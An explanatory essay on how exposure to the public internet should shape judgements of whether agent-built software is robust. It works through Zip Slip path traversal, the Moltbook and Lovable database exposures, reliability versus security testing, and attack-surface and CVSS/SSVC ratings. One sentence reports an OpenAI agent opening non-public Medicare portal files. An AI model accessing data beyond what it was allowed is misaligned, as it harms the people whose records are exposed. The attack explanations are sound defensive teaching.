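# Public exposure and hostile input: judging whether software built by AI agents is robust

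## Background: a program that passes its tests and the inputs it will meet

A coding agent is a program that uses an AI language model to write software. The user describes in ordinary words what the software should do, and the agent writes the code, runs it and fixes what goes wrong. Software is robust if it still behaves acceptably under conditions different from those in which it was tested. Some of these differences are accidents, such as a damaged file. Others are caused by people who want the program to misbehave, and any of them can reach a program on the public internet. Whether an agent has done good work depends partly on how much such attacks matter, which may depend on who can reach the program.

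Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a typical coding agent. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides its work into three phases that blend and repeat: the agent gathers context by reading files, takes action by editing them and running commands, and verifies the results, often by running tests. A test is code that feeds the software an input and compares the outcome with the correct one. In Anthropic's user guide *Loop engineering*, the agent makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the work, and the user then checks it by hand and writes the next request. Users can also set a condition for finishing, such as a number of tests passed, and another model sends the agent back to work until the condition holds or the permitted turns run out. Anthropic also recommends having a second agent review the code. If the condition is passing tests and there is no such review, anything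 the tests leave out has no effect on when the work stops.

Many users check only whether the program works. This is typical of "vibe coding", in which people describe the program they want and let the agent decide how to write it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025. Within weeks, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* that people were applying it to all programming with AI help. By May 2026, Willison (2026) had found, to his discomfort, that vibe coding and the more responsible practice he had contrasted with it were converging in his own work. According to *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the difficulty is that an implementation contains security decisions that the user often never states, such as how the code handles input from strangers,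 how it protects sensitive data and who can access what. The agent makes these decisions without telling the user, and a user who checks only the features doesn't examine them.

### The document importer

Suppose a user asks an agent for a program that imports documents. People give it an archive, which is a single file (such as a zip or tar file) that contains many others. The importer unpacks the archive into its own folder and lists the documents. Wu and colleagues mention an importer like this that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially crafted archive write files outside the importer's folder. Agents often leave flaws like this in code that works.

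The flaw is in how the agent's code handles file names. An archive stores each file under its full name, which may contain slashes and dots, as Android Developers' *Zip Path Traversal* explains. Suppose the importer's folder is `/srv/importer/inbox`. For each packed file, the code joins the stored name to the folder's path and writes the contents there. A file stored as `invoices/march.pdf` goes to `/srv/importer/inbox/invoices/march.pdf`, as intended. But two dots in a path mean "the folder above", so a file stored as `../app/start.py` goes to `/srv/importer/app/start.py`. If the importer keeps its own code there and has permission to write to it, unpacking the archive replaces part of the program, and the next time the importer starts, it will run code chosen by whoever made the archive.

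Security specialists call the flaw Zip Slip. The security company Snyk disclosed it in thousands of projects in June 2018, although flaws of this type had existed before. According to Snyk's *Zip Slip Vulnerability*, an attack needs a malicious archive and extraction code that does not check the file names inside the archive. The attacker can take control of the machine by overwriting a program file and then waiting for someone or something to run it. Overwriting a settings file can also do damage.

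The fix is a short check. Before writing a file, the importer works out where it would land and refuses if that is outside the folder. An agent may get this protection without planning for it. In the discussion of *PEP 706*, a proposal to make the programming language Python handle tar archives more safely, the proposer observed that Python's ready-made function for unpacking zip files is already strict about such names. An agent that calls that function builds an importer that is safe in this respect, while an agent that writes its own loop of half a dozen lines may not. Both importers handle ordinary archives the same way, so they pass the same tests.

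### Three settings for one program

On one person's laptop, the importer is a script that the owner runs on archives she picks, mostly her own old files and scans. Nobody else can start the script or send anything to it directly, but an archive she has downloaded or received by mail may come from a stranger.

In an office, a team of twenty uses the importer. It now runs on a server, a computer that stores a site or an app and delivers it on request. Team members connect to it with clients. *How the web works*, MDN's introduction for beginners, defines clients as people's connected devices and the software on them that accesses the web, usually a browser. The importer records each document in a database, an organised store of information that programs can search and change. A login, the step at which a person proves who they are, usually with a password, restricts the tool to the team. The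 archives come from colleagues, who received some of them from customers and suppliers.

On the public web, the importer sits behind an upload page. Anyone with the address can send it an archive, and the owner may never learn who did. Putting a program online takes little effort. TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount of confidential data* that users of Grok Build, a coding agent from Musk's company, could publish an app from the chat window, and that the default audience was "Anyone with the link". A user can therefore make a private program public without changing its code, and perhaps without noticing.

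The importer's code may be identical and equally breakable in all three places. Snyk notes that attackers can exploit Zip Slip on users' own machines as well as on servers. But the importer's exposure, meaning who can get input to it, by which routes and for how long, differs from place to place.

### Terms for judging the importer

In each setting the importer is the agent's *artifact*, meaning the software the agent leaves behind that others will run. Scripts, tools, apps and services are all artifacts, but the agent's explanations to the user are not.

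A *functional check* tests whether the artifact does what the user asked, on the inputs the tester thought of. The agent might pack three documents into an archive, give it to the importer and confirm that all three appear in the folder with their contents intact. The user who tries the upload page with files from her desktop is also running a functional check. These checks can show that the importer unpacks what it should, but they show that it refuses what it should only if the tester thought to include something it should refuse. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) makes the same point about programs that reassemble fragments of network messages. The tests reward correct reassembly and never a refusal, so passing them is no evidence of how a program handles an attack.

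*Malformed input* breaks the expected format, by accident or by design. An archive may be malformed because the connection dropped halfway through the upload, or because someone falsified the sizes recorded inside it to try to crash the importer. *Hostile input* is input that someone has chosen for an effect that the artifact's owner would not permit. The archive containing `../app/start.py` is hostile but well formed, so an importer that rejected every malformed archive would still accept it. The zip specification allows such a name, as Snyk points out, but common archiving tools do not usually let people store one, so the attacker has to craft the archive specially.

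The owner's permission matters to this definition because the same feature of an archive can be useful or harmful. The opening post of *Policies for tarfile.extractall, a.k.a. fixing CVE-2007-4559*, a discussion among Python's developers (the number identifies a publicly catalogued flaw), contrasts two uses of the tar format. Restoring a workstation from a backup should bring back everything faithfully, including links to system configuration. For someone unpacking a bundle of data, a link that puts the password file in a public place would be a disaster. The importer's owner wants documents and has not given anyone permission to touch the rest of the machine.

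The remaining terms concern what people may fairly expect. The *perturbation set* contains the departures from the tested conditions that the artifact ought to survive. For the importer, it surely includes an empty archive, an accented file name and an interrupted upload. An artifact can survive a departure without completing its task. For example, the importer survives an interrupted upload if it rejects the upload with a clear message and leaves the existing documents unchanged. The *perturbation boundary* separates these departures from those too remote to count against the work. A memory fault that changes one letter of a file name as the importer writes it would fall outside the boundary for almost any importer. It is harder to say whether the crafted archive falls inside or outside.

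### Why some boundary is necessary

Every program fails on some input. Even a carefully written importer will run out of disk space if the archive is large enough, and it depends on an operating system and third-party libraries that may contain undiscovered faults.

Python's module for tar archives shows how long the list of possible failures is. Its `fully_trusted` setting follows everything the archive specifies, while its `data` setting blocks writing outside the destination folder and links that lead out of it. The `data` setting, the default since version 3.14, is meant to stop archives like the one that overwrites `start.py`. But Python's maintainers warn in the documentation that no setting blocks every dangerous feature, and that nobody should extract archives from untrusted sources without inspecting them first. They also suggest further precautions, in a list they describe as incomplete,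 including limits on memory, disk and processor use, limits on the number and size of files, checks on the characters and endings of file names, and a check for names that collide on systems that ignore capital letters. The module also offers no protection against an attacker who tampers with the folder during extraction.

In June 2025, the Python Software Foundation's advisory *PSF-2025-9* (2025) disclosed a flaw in the protection itself, which let archives cause writes outside the folder even under the `data` setting. Suppose an agent had built the importer a month earlier, and had looked up the recommended setting and used it. Some conceivable archive would still have defeated that importer. If failure on a conceivable input were enough to show bad work, every program would be bad, and we could not distinguish this agent's careful work from that of an agent that joined names to paths without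 checking them.

Judging an importer only by its tests would be too lenient. One that passed them would be beyond criticism even if it lost every document in an archive because one had an accent in its name. The user asked for an importer that works on her archives, and the three documents in the test were only a sample of them. The importer therefore has to be judged on more than the tested inputs but not on every conceivable input, and whoever judges it needs a reason for where they draw the line.

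### The thesis

*RFC 1122* (1989) offers one candidate for that reason. It sets requirements for the software of connected computers and was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It says developers should deal with "every conceivable error, no matter how unlikely", because "sooner or later" a packet (a unit of data on the network) will arrive with that very combination of errors. They should also assume that the network is full of malevolent senders whose packets are designed to have the worst possible effect. Nobody could meet this demand literally, because it sets no limit on the errors to handle. The reason behind it is more useful. An unlikely input matters because, on an open network, it will eventually arrive. This matters less where few people can send anything.

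The same passage contains a better-known rule, to be liberal in what one accepts and conservative in what one sends. *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* argues that the rule never ignored security, and cites the warning about malevolent senders, though a reader could take the rule as advice to tolerate bad input. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, returned to the rule and argued for active maintenance, in which specifications and software change over time to remove ambiguity. The 1989 text also includes the caveat that the internet's most serious problems had come from improbable events setting off mechanisms nobody had foreseen, not from malice, so attackers are only one reason to look beyond the tested inputs.

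Applied to the work of coding agents, the argument from arrival becomes a thesis in two parts:

1. Public exposure makes hostile input an expected condition. If anyone on the internet can send archives to the importer, then over its working life somebody probably will send one that is meant to do harm.
2. The perturbation boundary should therefore move with exposure. The more people who can get input to an artifact, and the more freely they can do so, the more kinds of hostile input belong among the things it ought to survive.

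The first part is a factual claim, which evidence about what public services receive can support or undermine. The second is a claim about fair judgement, and it follows from the first only if people are entitled to expect an artifact to survive the conditions it will probably meet. Someone could accept that attacks will come and still think that defending against them is the owner's responsibility, or a separate job the user should have asked for. It is also possible to doubt that an attack is likely but want the protection anyway, because one successful attack could do so much damage.

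Python's developers already reason in a similar way. In the *PEP 706* discussion, the proposer distinguished people who know little about the archive they are unpacking, and who need the secure option, from people who know and trust theirs. A stricter default could break working code for the second group. Python would show a warning during the change-over, and the proposer listed ignoring it as one possible response, calling that "perfect for a quick personal script".

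If the thesis is right, the importer that joins names to paths without checking them could be acceptable as a script for its owner's own files but is defective behind a public upload page, even though it passed the same tests in both places. The thesis doesn't immediately settle the case of the team of twenty, because the login limits who can upload an archive but not who can make one.

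## How ordinary failures differ from attacks, and where the difference breaks down

A damaged archive and a crafted one can both break the importer, but they are different kinds of event. Anyone judging the importer therefore can't treat the crafted archive like any other unusual input and ask only how often one turns up. Engineers have traditionally kept the two apart. Reliability specialists measured how often systems fail in ordinary use, while security specialists studied how people make them fail, and the two groups tested software in different ways. The distinction is justified, but people often draw it in the wrong place.

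### Testing against expected use

Reliability engineering estimates how often a system will fail. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) applies it to software. All but the most trivial programs accept too many inputs to test them all, and changing a single bit may turn an input that works into one that fails. The paper therefore treats inputs as arriving at random and describes them with an *operational profile*, a list of the program's inputs and their relative frequencies. The tester chooses test cases in proportion to those frequencies, has faults corrected as they are found, and continues until failures are rare enough.

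The office importer's profile might be 90 percent zip files of letters and invoices, 9 percent scans and 1 percent archives with accented file names. A tester with 1,000 test archives would then use about 900, 90 and 10 of these, respectively.

The probability that a program fails on its next run is the sum of *p*(*x*) over all the inputs that make it fail, where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the next input is *x*. If the program and these probabilities stay the same, Musa and Ackerman expect λτ failures in τ hours of processor time, where λ is a constant failure rate. They also model programs under repair, whose failure rate falls as developers correct faults. In their example, testers saw 98 failures in about 11 hours of processor time. Using the model, the testers can be 95 percent confident that the program now fails at most 1.467 times an hour, and that they will reach their target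 of 0.05 failures an hour within another 10.2 hours. A manager can use these estimates to decide when to stop testing.

An input that makes the program fail adds almost nothing to the sum if it is rare enough. Suppose that one in ten million of the archives the office ordinarily receives contains a file name that points outside the importer's folder. A set of 1,000 tests chosen in proportion to use has about one chance in ten thousand of including such an archive. The importer will get a good score, and the score will be accurate, because this flaw will hardly ever cause trouble as long as the archives keep coming from the same sources.

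### Satan's computer

Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, describe cryptographic protocols as programs for which good average performance means little. These protocols are exchanges of coded messages that computers use to verify each other's identity and agree on secret keys. Most involve only two to five messages, yet a serious error in a protocol by Denning and Sacco went unnoticed for twelve years, and one in a protocol that Needham helped design went unnoticed for seventeen.

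The error that went unnoticed for seventeen years resembles a trick for beating a grandmaster at postal chess, credited to John Conway. The player takes on two grandmasters at once, playing white against one and black against the other, and copies each one's moves to the other. In the protocol, an attacker called Charlie does this with messages. Alice starts a conversation with Charlie, who passes her opening message to Bob as if he were Alice. Bob replies with a challenge that only Alice can decode. Charlie forwards it to Alice, who decodes it and sends him the answer. He passes the answer to Bob, who now believes that he is talking to Alice. Honest users don't relay one another's messages like this, so tests modelled on their traffic would have been very unlikely to reveal the error.

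Anderson and Needham say these protocols are difficult because an opponent can alter messages at will. A network under the opponent's control gives "answers which are subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They call it Satan's computer and contrast it with Murphy's computer, an ordinary one where things go wrong by accident. The opponent need not be brilliant, since surveys of banking systems and utility meters had found that most actual security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design and management.

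### Time and effort

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues wanted to measure security by how a system behaves under attack instead of by counting its safeguards, just as engineers measure reliability by how a system behaves in use. They compared a security breach to a failure and treated attackers, like ordinary users, as a source of inputs.

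They found it hardest to carry over the idea of time. Reliability engineers usually assume that a program with accidental faults may fail whenever people use it. A program with a security flaw may run indefinitely without a breach if nobody attacks it. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replace time with the attacker's effort, which includes money, time, skill and experience, and may include practice on a different system. If *E* is the effort needed for the next breach, then

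*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*)

is the probability that the system withstands an attack on which someone spends effort *e*.

An owner usually wants to know how likely a breach is during the system's lifetime. That depends on both *R* and how much effort attackers will spend in that time. Littlewood and colleagues separate the two and treat resistance to a given effort as a property of the system. On this view, the importer may be equally resistant on the laptop and on the public web, because the code is the same, but strangers can more easily spend effort attacking the public one.

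Effort is harder to record than processor time, and several members of the group later ran experiments. *On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues) describes a pilot study of whether researchers could collect the necessary data. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) describes two experiments on the problems of measuring the effort and reward of attacks.

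### Three criteria

People who distinguish attacks from ordinary failures may have any of three criteria in mind:

- *Intent* is what the sender wants. An attack comes from someone who means to do harm.
- *Form* is whether the input follows the expected format. An attack uses input that breaks it.
- *Selection* is how the input came to be the one the program received. Ordinary input comes from normal use, while an attacker searches for an input because it causes a failure.

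All three criteria often apply at once, as when a criminal who wants to take over a server searches for a malformed file that will let her in. People therefore tend to treat the criteria as one, and only less typical cases show which of them explains why attacks need different tests.

### Intent

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, classifies what can go wrong with computer systems, partly by intent. A *fault* is the cause of a problem, an *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *failure* occurs when the system stops delivering correct service. The paper classifies faults from eight viewpoints, including whether the fault is inside or outside the system. A fault is malicious if a person introduced it to cause harm.

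In the importer, the missing check on file names is an internal fault, which lies dormant until an archive activates it. The archive containing `../app/start.py` is an external fault. The overwritten program file is an error, and the failure comes when the importer restarts and runs the attacker's code. Only the archive is malicious. As Avižienis and colleagues point out, the flaw that an attack exploits is typically a developer's honest mistake.

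Now suppose the archive comes from a colleague's homemade backup script. The script recorded file names relative to some other folder, and one of them happens to be `../app/start.py`. The importer handles this archive exactly as it handles the attacker's, so it overwrites the same program file and no longer works, even though nobody meant any harm.

Barton Miller, Lars Fredriksen and Bryan So (1990) studied harm caused without intent in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. One of them had been working over a telephone line during a storm when noise on the line inserted stray characters into what he typed, and he was surprised that these characters crashed standard programs. The researchers wrote a program called fuzz, which produces streams of random characters, and fed its output to almost 90 utilities, the small standard programs that come with the Unix operating system.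 They tested several versions of Unix and counted a program as failing if it crashed or stopped responding. On each version, roughly a quarter to a third of the programs they tested failed.

Attackers could exploit some of these kinds of faults. One came from reading input into a fixed space in memory without checking its length, the same programming practice behind a hole that the internet worm of 1988 had used to break into machines. Input that is too long overwrites whatever lies beyond that space. Random characters usually just crash the program, but an attacker can choose characters that make it run her own instructions. The researchers found other bugs that might indicate future security holes, but they didn't show that every crash could become a break-in. The study shows that a developer who ignores a flaw because nobody would want to attack the program may also be ignoring an ordinary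 reliability problem.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. The agent's intent made no difference to how well the files were protected, though people may disagree about whether an AI agent can intend harm.

Intent matters in court, and it helps predict what an intruder will do next. It is much less useful for judging software, because a program receives only the input, not the sender's reason for sending it. Avižienis and colleagues compare an intrusion to physical interference, such as radiation, that gets through where a machine lacks shielding. In both cases, something outside the system does damage because of a weakness inside it, and the developer can remove the weakness without knowing what will come through.

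### Form

An attack can also use entirely valid input. Anderson and Needham describe a fraud against one of Britain's largest banks. The bank stored an encrypted copy of each customer's PIN on the card so that its cash machines could check PINs while its central computers were busy overnight. A thief changed the account number on his own card to someone else's and typed his own PIN. The machine paid out because the card's format was valid, the PIN was right, and the bank had not linked the PIN to the account number.

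Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a similar problem in early 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had vibe-coded it without writing any of the code himself. The security company Wiz examined the site and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that anyone could read and change everything in its database by sending ordinary requests. The database lacked *row-level security*, a feature that controls which records each person may see or change.

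#### How row-level security works

Moltbook used Supabase, a service that hosts databases and lets a web page query them directly. A database stores records in tables, with one row for each record. If an agent built the importer on Supabase, it might create a table called `documents`, with a row for each document and a column giving the owner of that document. A request would then go through these steps:

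1. A visitor opens the site and her browser downloads the page's code. The code contains the address of the database and a public key, which tells Supabase which project the request concerns.
2. The page uses the address and the key to ask the database for something, such as a list of document titles. If the visitor has logged in, the request also carries proof of who she is.
3. If row-level security is on, the database checks each row against a rule written for that table. The rule might be that the document's owner must be the person who has logged in.
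4. The database returns only the rows that satisfy the rule. A stranger who asks for everyone's documents gets an empty list or an error message.

If row-level security is off, the database skips the check and returns any data requested. A rule that lets everyone see every row has the same effect. Whether the public key is dangerous therefore depends on the rules behind it. As Wiz notes, Supabase is designed for certain keys to be public, so finding one in a page's code doesn't prove that the site has a flaw.

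A functional check can easily miss that a database has no rule limiting users to their own documents. When the owner logs in and opens her list, the page requests only her documents, and the database returns them with or without the rule. To detect the missing rule, someone has to request another person's documents and see whether the database refuses.

#### Reading Moltbook's database

Wiz's researchers found the public key within minutes, in code that the site sent to every visitor. They queried the database for agents' names and the secret tokens that agents used to log in, and it returned both. The database held 1.5 million of these tokens, which would have let an attacker post as any agent on the site. By Wiz's count, it also exposed 35,000 email addresses, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* gives 30,000. It exposed 4,060 private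 conversations too, and in some of them agents had shared passwords and keys for other services.

The researchers could also edit posts, and changed one to prove it. Read and write permissions in a database are set separately. Moltbook's first fixes, on the evening of 31 January, stopped strangers from reading the most sensitive tables, but about an hour later Wiz found that anyone could still edit posts. Moltbook fixed this within 15 minutes.

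A stricter definition of the expected format could save the criterion of form in the case of the crafted archive, but not in the case of Moltbook. The importer's developer could decide that a valid file name never contains two dots as a folder, and the archive would then count as malformed. On Moltbook, an administrator and a stranger can send identical requests for the same rows, and the site should answer only the administrator. However strict the format is, the database still has to check who is asking and what that person may see.

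#### The scans of Lovable apps

Many other apps had the same weakness as Moltbook. Lovable, a Swedish company's platform, turns a plain-language description into a working web app, usually with a Supabase database. The *statement on CVE 2025 48757* (2025) describes a scan of 1,645 Lovable projects in March 2025. A script visited each project's homepage, recorded the requests that the page sent to outside services, and then changed each one to request all the data available at that address. The scan found inadequate row-level security at 303 addresses in 170 projects, about 10.3 percent of those scanned.

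In autumn 2026 the German security firm Crissy Field published a much larger scan. As Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* explains, the firm found the projects through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It sent their databases requests that could only read data, using the key that each page gives to every visitor's browser. The results narrow down as follows:

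- The firm scanned 159,041 Lovable projects.
- Of these, 34,545 used Supabase.
- Of the projects on Supabase, 24,664 returned database records without a login.
- Email addresses were readable on 7,403 sites.

Some reports wrongly described all 159,041 projects as exposed. The 24,664 projects that returned records are about 71 percent of those on Supabase, and Crissy Field warns that this is not a confirmed leak rate either. A restaurant's database may contain a menu that it wants strangers to read, for instance. Email addresses are a better sign of trouble, though a site may publish some deliberately. Other findings are unlikely to have an innocent explanation. According to Cybernews, one service provider's database returned more than 1,000 passport records, and a lifestyle forum's returned over 200,000 chat messages.

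The two scans measured different things, so they don't show that the problem grew sevenfold in a year and a half. In the earlier scan, 10.3 percent of all projects had inadequate rules. The later figure of 71 percent covers only projects on Supabase and counts any that returned records, even if those records were meant to be public.

### Selection

A person who only clicked through Moltbook's pages would not have requested other agents' login tokens. Wiz's researchers requested them because they were looking for a request that the database should refuse. Another security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same weakness independently. The crafted archive and the relayed messages also exist because somebody looked for an input that would work. This selection of inputs, rather than intent or form, explains why tests in proportion to normal use can miss an attack. An attacker has no reason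 to choose inputs according to how often they occur in normal use.

An attacker's search also becomes more likely to succeed as it goes on. When Wiz's researchers asked for tables that didn't exist, the error messages gave hints about the names of tables that did. Littlewood and colleagues use the simpler example of an attacker who tries passwords at random without repeating any. If there are *n* possible passwords and *m* have already failed, her next attempt succeeds with probability 1/(*n* − *m*). With 10,000 possible codes, her first guess has one chance in 10,000, but after 9,900 wrong guesses the next has one chance in 100. In the simplest reliability model, every input has the same probability of causing a failure, however many inputs the program has already handled correctly. A long run without failures is then evidence that the program is reliable, but during a search it may mean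 that the attacker is close to succeeding.

#### Adding attacks to the profile

Adding attacks to the operational profile in proportion to how often they occur is better than leaving them out, but it gives a misleading result even when the tester has the proportion exactly right. Under this approach, if one upload in a hundred is hostile, one test archive in a hundred should be hostile too.

Suppose the public importer refuses any file name that contains two dots as a folder. The tester prepares 10,000 archives, of which 100 are copies of attacks that other sites have received. All 100 use two dots, the importer refuses them all, and the measured failure rate is zero. An attacker tries two dots and fails. She then makes an archive containing a link to a folder outside the inbox, followed by a file to be written through that link. The importer's check doesn't cover links, so the importer writes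 the file outside the inbox. From then on she sends only archives of this kind, and tells others how to make them. One upload in a hundred is still hostile, as the tester assumed, but nearly all hostile uploads now succeed.

The tester had estimated how often attacks arrive but could not estimate which attacks people would choose once they knew how this importer behaved. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that security never has a fixed operational profile. Attackers abandon methods that stop working and invent new ones that neither they nor the owner had thought of at the start. One success can also lead to many more, because some flaws are very easy to exploit again.

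The same paper also questions how fundamental this difference is. To the owner, a strange input is unexpected whether an attacker invented it or it arose by chance. The paper suggests that nature at its most extreme may surprise people more than other people can. This fairly describes the owner's first surprise, but attacks and accidents differ afterwards. If the owner blocks links, accidents involving other features of archives become no more common, but an attacker has a reason to look for another method.

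#### When accidents find the same input

Enough ordinary use can produce the same input as a search. Take again the archive that turns up once in ten million uploads. The chance that a service receives at least one such archive among *N* ordinary uploads is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is one in ten million. If *N* is also ten million, the chance is about 63 percent. A very popular importer would therefore probably receive such an archive without any attacker, so its arrival doesn't show that somebody searched for it.

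The accident is still less dangerous than the attack. It overwrites whichever file its name happens to match, and it happens on average once in ten million uploads. An attacker chooses to overwrite `start.py` because the importer will run it, and can send the archive again the same afternoon.

Random testing of the kind that Miller, Fredriksen and So invented is also a search, though an undirected one. It needs no knowledge of the program and finds inputs that normal use would rarely produce. But random characters almost never form a valid archive, and even more rarely a valid request with the right key, so this method would probably have missed both the importer's flaw and Moltbook's. To find them, a tester has to start with an outcome the owner would not permit, such as a file outside the folder or a stranger reading private messages, and look for an input that causes it. Sometimes this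 is quick, since one archive is enough to test how the importer handles two dots in a file name, and one request without a login can show that a private table is open.

The definition of *hostile input* fits this criterion because it doesn't require the sender to be malicious. A well-meaning researcher's request for private data counts as hostile if the owner has not agreed to it, because a database that returns the data to her would also return it to a thief who made the same request.

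#### What exposure changes

How many programs one search can cover depends partly on the flaw. Missing row-level security is a *repeated flaw*, a weakness that occurs in the same form in many programs, so one search can find it in all of them. Crissy Field didn't have to know anything about a particular restaurant or forum to include it in the scan. The error in Needham's protocol was a *one-off flaw*, specific to one design, and somebody had to study that design to find it. An obscure public app may escape that kind of study, but its obscurity gives it little protection against a scan.

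The owner of the laptop importer may reasonably ignore the one archive in ten million that breaks it. Her own files are very unlikely to produce it, and she may have no reason to think anyone is trying to send her one. If she puts the importer behind a public upload page, her own archives will be as harmless as before, but strangers can now search for one that breaks it. She can no longer infer from a long record of successful imports that such an archive will rarely arrive. How soon one is likely to arrive depends on how much searching strangers actually do.

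## What exposure consists of and how it is rated

People can search a program for flaws only if their input reaches it. Exposure also depends on how easily strangers can find the artifact, since a server that would answer anyone hears only from those who have its address. Rating the importer's exposure therefore means answering four questions:

- *Who can send it input?* This may be only the owner, twenty colleagues, or anyone with an internet connection. It includes people who act through somebody else, such as a supplier whose archive a colleague uploads.
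- *By which routes?* Input may come through an upload page, a login form, a file on disk or a database that the importer reads.
- *How easily can strangers find it?* They may need a secret address, or a search engine may list the page.
- *For how long does it stay reachable?* The owner may put up a demonstration for an afternoon, or forget it and leave it running for years.

### Exposure, vulnerability and impact

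The owner can change all four answers without editing a line of code. Whether the code contains a flaw is a separate matter. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, define vulnerability by comparing what a system does with what its designers intended. If Beh(Actual) is the set of all sequences of steps that the system can go through, and Beh(Intend) is the set that it should be able to go through, then

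Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

contains everything the system can do but shouldn't. A run in which the importer writes `../app/start.py` outside its folder belongs to this set on the laptop as much as on the public web.

Impact is the harm a failure would cause. A public importer might run in a temporary environment that holds one upload and disappears afterwards, so an attacker who took it over would gain little. The laptop script is much less exposed, but it may have access to all its owner's photographs, passwords and tax records. An importer can score high on any one of exposure, vulnerability and impact, and low on the other two.

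### The attack surface

Security engineers measure part of exposure by counting the opportunities a system offers attackers. Michael Howard of Microsoft began with 17 features of Windows that offered likely opportunities for attack, such as open network connections and enabled guest accounts. He weighted each feature by how likely attackers were to use it, then added up the weighted counts to get one number for each version of Windows. Howard and colleagues extended the list to 20 features. They counted opportunities because a count of known bugs leaves out undiscovered ones, which an attacker might use. On this measure, switching on Microsoft's web server made Windows NT 4.0 far more attackable but Windows Server 2003 only slightly more so.

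The method depended on Howard's knowledge of Windows. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System’s Attack Surface*, report that when they tried it on four versions of Linux, they found no systematic way to choose the features or the weights. They replaced the list of features with three sets:

- *Entry points and exit points* are the pieces of code that receive data from outside the system or send data out. An entry point is direct if it takes the data from outside itself, and indirect if another piece of code hands the data on to it.
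- *Channels* are the means of connecting to the system, such as a network connection.
- *Untrusted data items* are stored items, such as files, cookies and database records, through which an attacker can pass data to the system or get data from it.

Together these sets are the system's *attack surface*. System A has a larger attack surface than system B if each of A's sets contains everything in B's and at least one contains something more. Manadhata and Wing prove that, other things being equal, A is then open to every potential attack that B is, and to some others. If an agent gives the importer a new button that fetches archives from a web address, without removing anything, the attack surface grows. The definition can't rank an importer that has only an upload page against one that has only a watched folder, because neither surface contains the other.

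Some entry points are also more useful to attackers than others. Manadhata and Wing weigh each item by the ratio of its *damage potential* to the *effort* an attacker needs to use it. They estimate the damage potential of a piece of code from the privileges it runs with, and effort from the access rights an attacker needs. Suppose the owner scores ordinary privileges as 3 and full control of the machine as 5, and scores effort as 3 with a login and 1 without. The upload function contributes 3/3 = 1 behind the office login and 3/1 = 3 without it. If it also runs with full control, it contributes 5/1 = 5. These scores are invented, but they show how one decision by an agent can outweigh several extra entry points.

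The damage half of the ratio reflects impact, so the measure mixes impact with exposure. It also leaves out much of exposure. The model has a single adversary, so it doesn't distinguish between an upload page that twenty people can reach and one that a billion can. Nor does it account for how easy the page is to find or how long it stays up. Manadhata and Wing compare only similar systems in the same environment, so their ranking can show that one public importer has a larger attack surface than another, but not that the public importer is more exposed than the laptop script.

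#### The importer's entry points

The categories are still a good way to list what people can reach. In all three settings, the function that joins a stored name to the folder's path is an indirect entry point. The direct ones differ:

- *On the laptop*, they are the command the owner types, the function that opens the archive and the function that reads the settings file. The archive is an untrusted data item, and the script opens no network channel.
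- *In the office*, the server adds a login form, an upload function and a search box. The importer also reads back records from its database, whose titles may come from a customer's file names. Colleagues connect over the office network.
- *On the public web*, the upload function takes archives from anyone. So may an administration page, if the same server runs one and the agent forgot to restrict it. If visitors' browsers query the database directly, as they do with Supabase, the database is another way in.

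Exit points help attackers too. The error messages that gave Wiz's researchers hints about Moltbook's table names left through one.

The importer's *exposure surface* consists of the points that people the owner distrusts can reach, either directly or through other systems. The laptop's command line is not part of it, because only the owner types there. The function that opens archives is part of it in every setting where a stranger may have made the archive.

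### Two rating schemes

Owners who have to decide which flaws to fix first want something quicker than a list of entry points. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a flaw a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports security response teams, manages it. One component of the score is the *attack vector*, which has four values. CERT/CC's *Attack Vector*, from a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines them roughly as follows:

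- *Network*: the flawed system takes input from a network, and the attackers may be anywhere, up to the entire internet.
- *Adjacent*: the attack has to come from the same limited network, such as one Wi-Fi network or the inside of a company's private one.
- *Local*: the flawed system does not take input from a network itself. The attacker works on the machine or gets someone to open a malicious file.
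- *Physical*: the attacker has to touch the device.

Attack vector scores rise from physical to network, on the assumption that more people can attack remotely than with physical access. The attack vector therefore roughly indicates who can send input.

The other scheme, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), helps people decide how urgently to act. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute created it in 2019 with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. One of its inputs is exposure, for which CERT/CC's *Gathering Information About System Exposure* gives three values. *Small* means a local program or a highly controlled network. *Controlled* means a networked service with some restrictions or protections. *Open* means the internet or another network where nobody can plausibly restrict access.

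Applied to the importer's unchecked file names, the two schemes give these ratings:

| Setting | CVSS attack vector | SSVC exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Script on a laptop | Local | Small by definition, but often controlled in practice |
| Office tool, reachable only from inside | Network, which the owner may change to adjacent | Controlled |
| Office tool, with a login page on the internet | Network | Controlled |
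| Public upload page | Network | Open |

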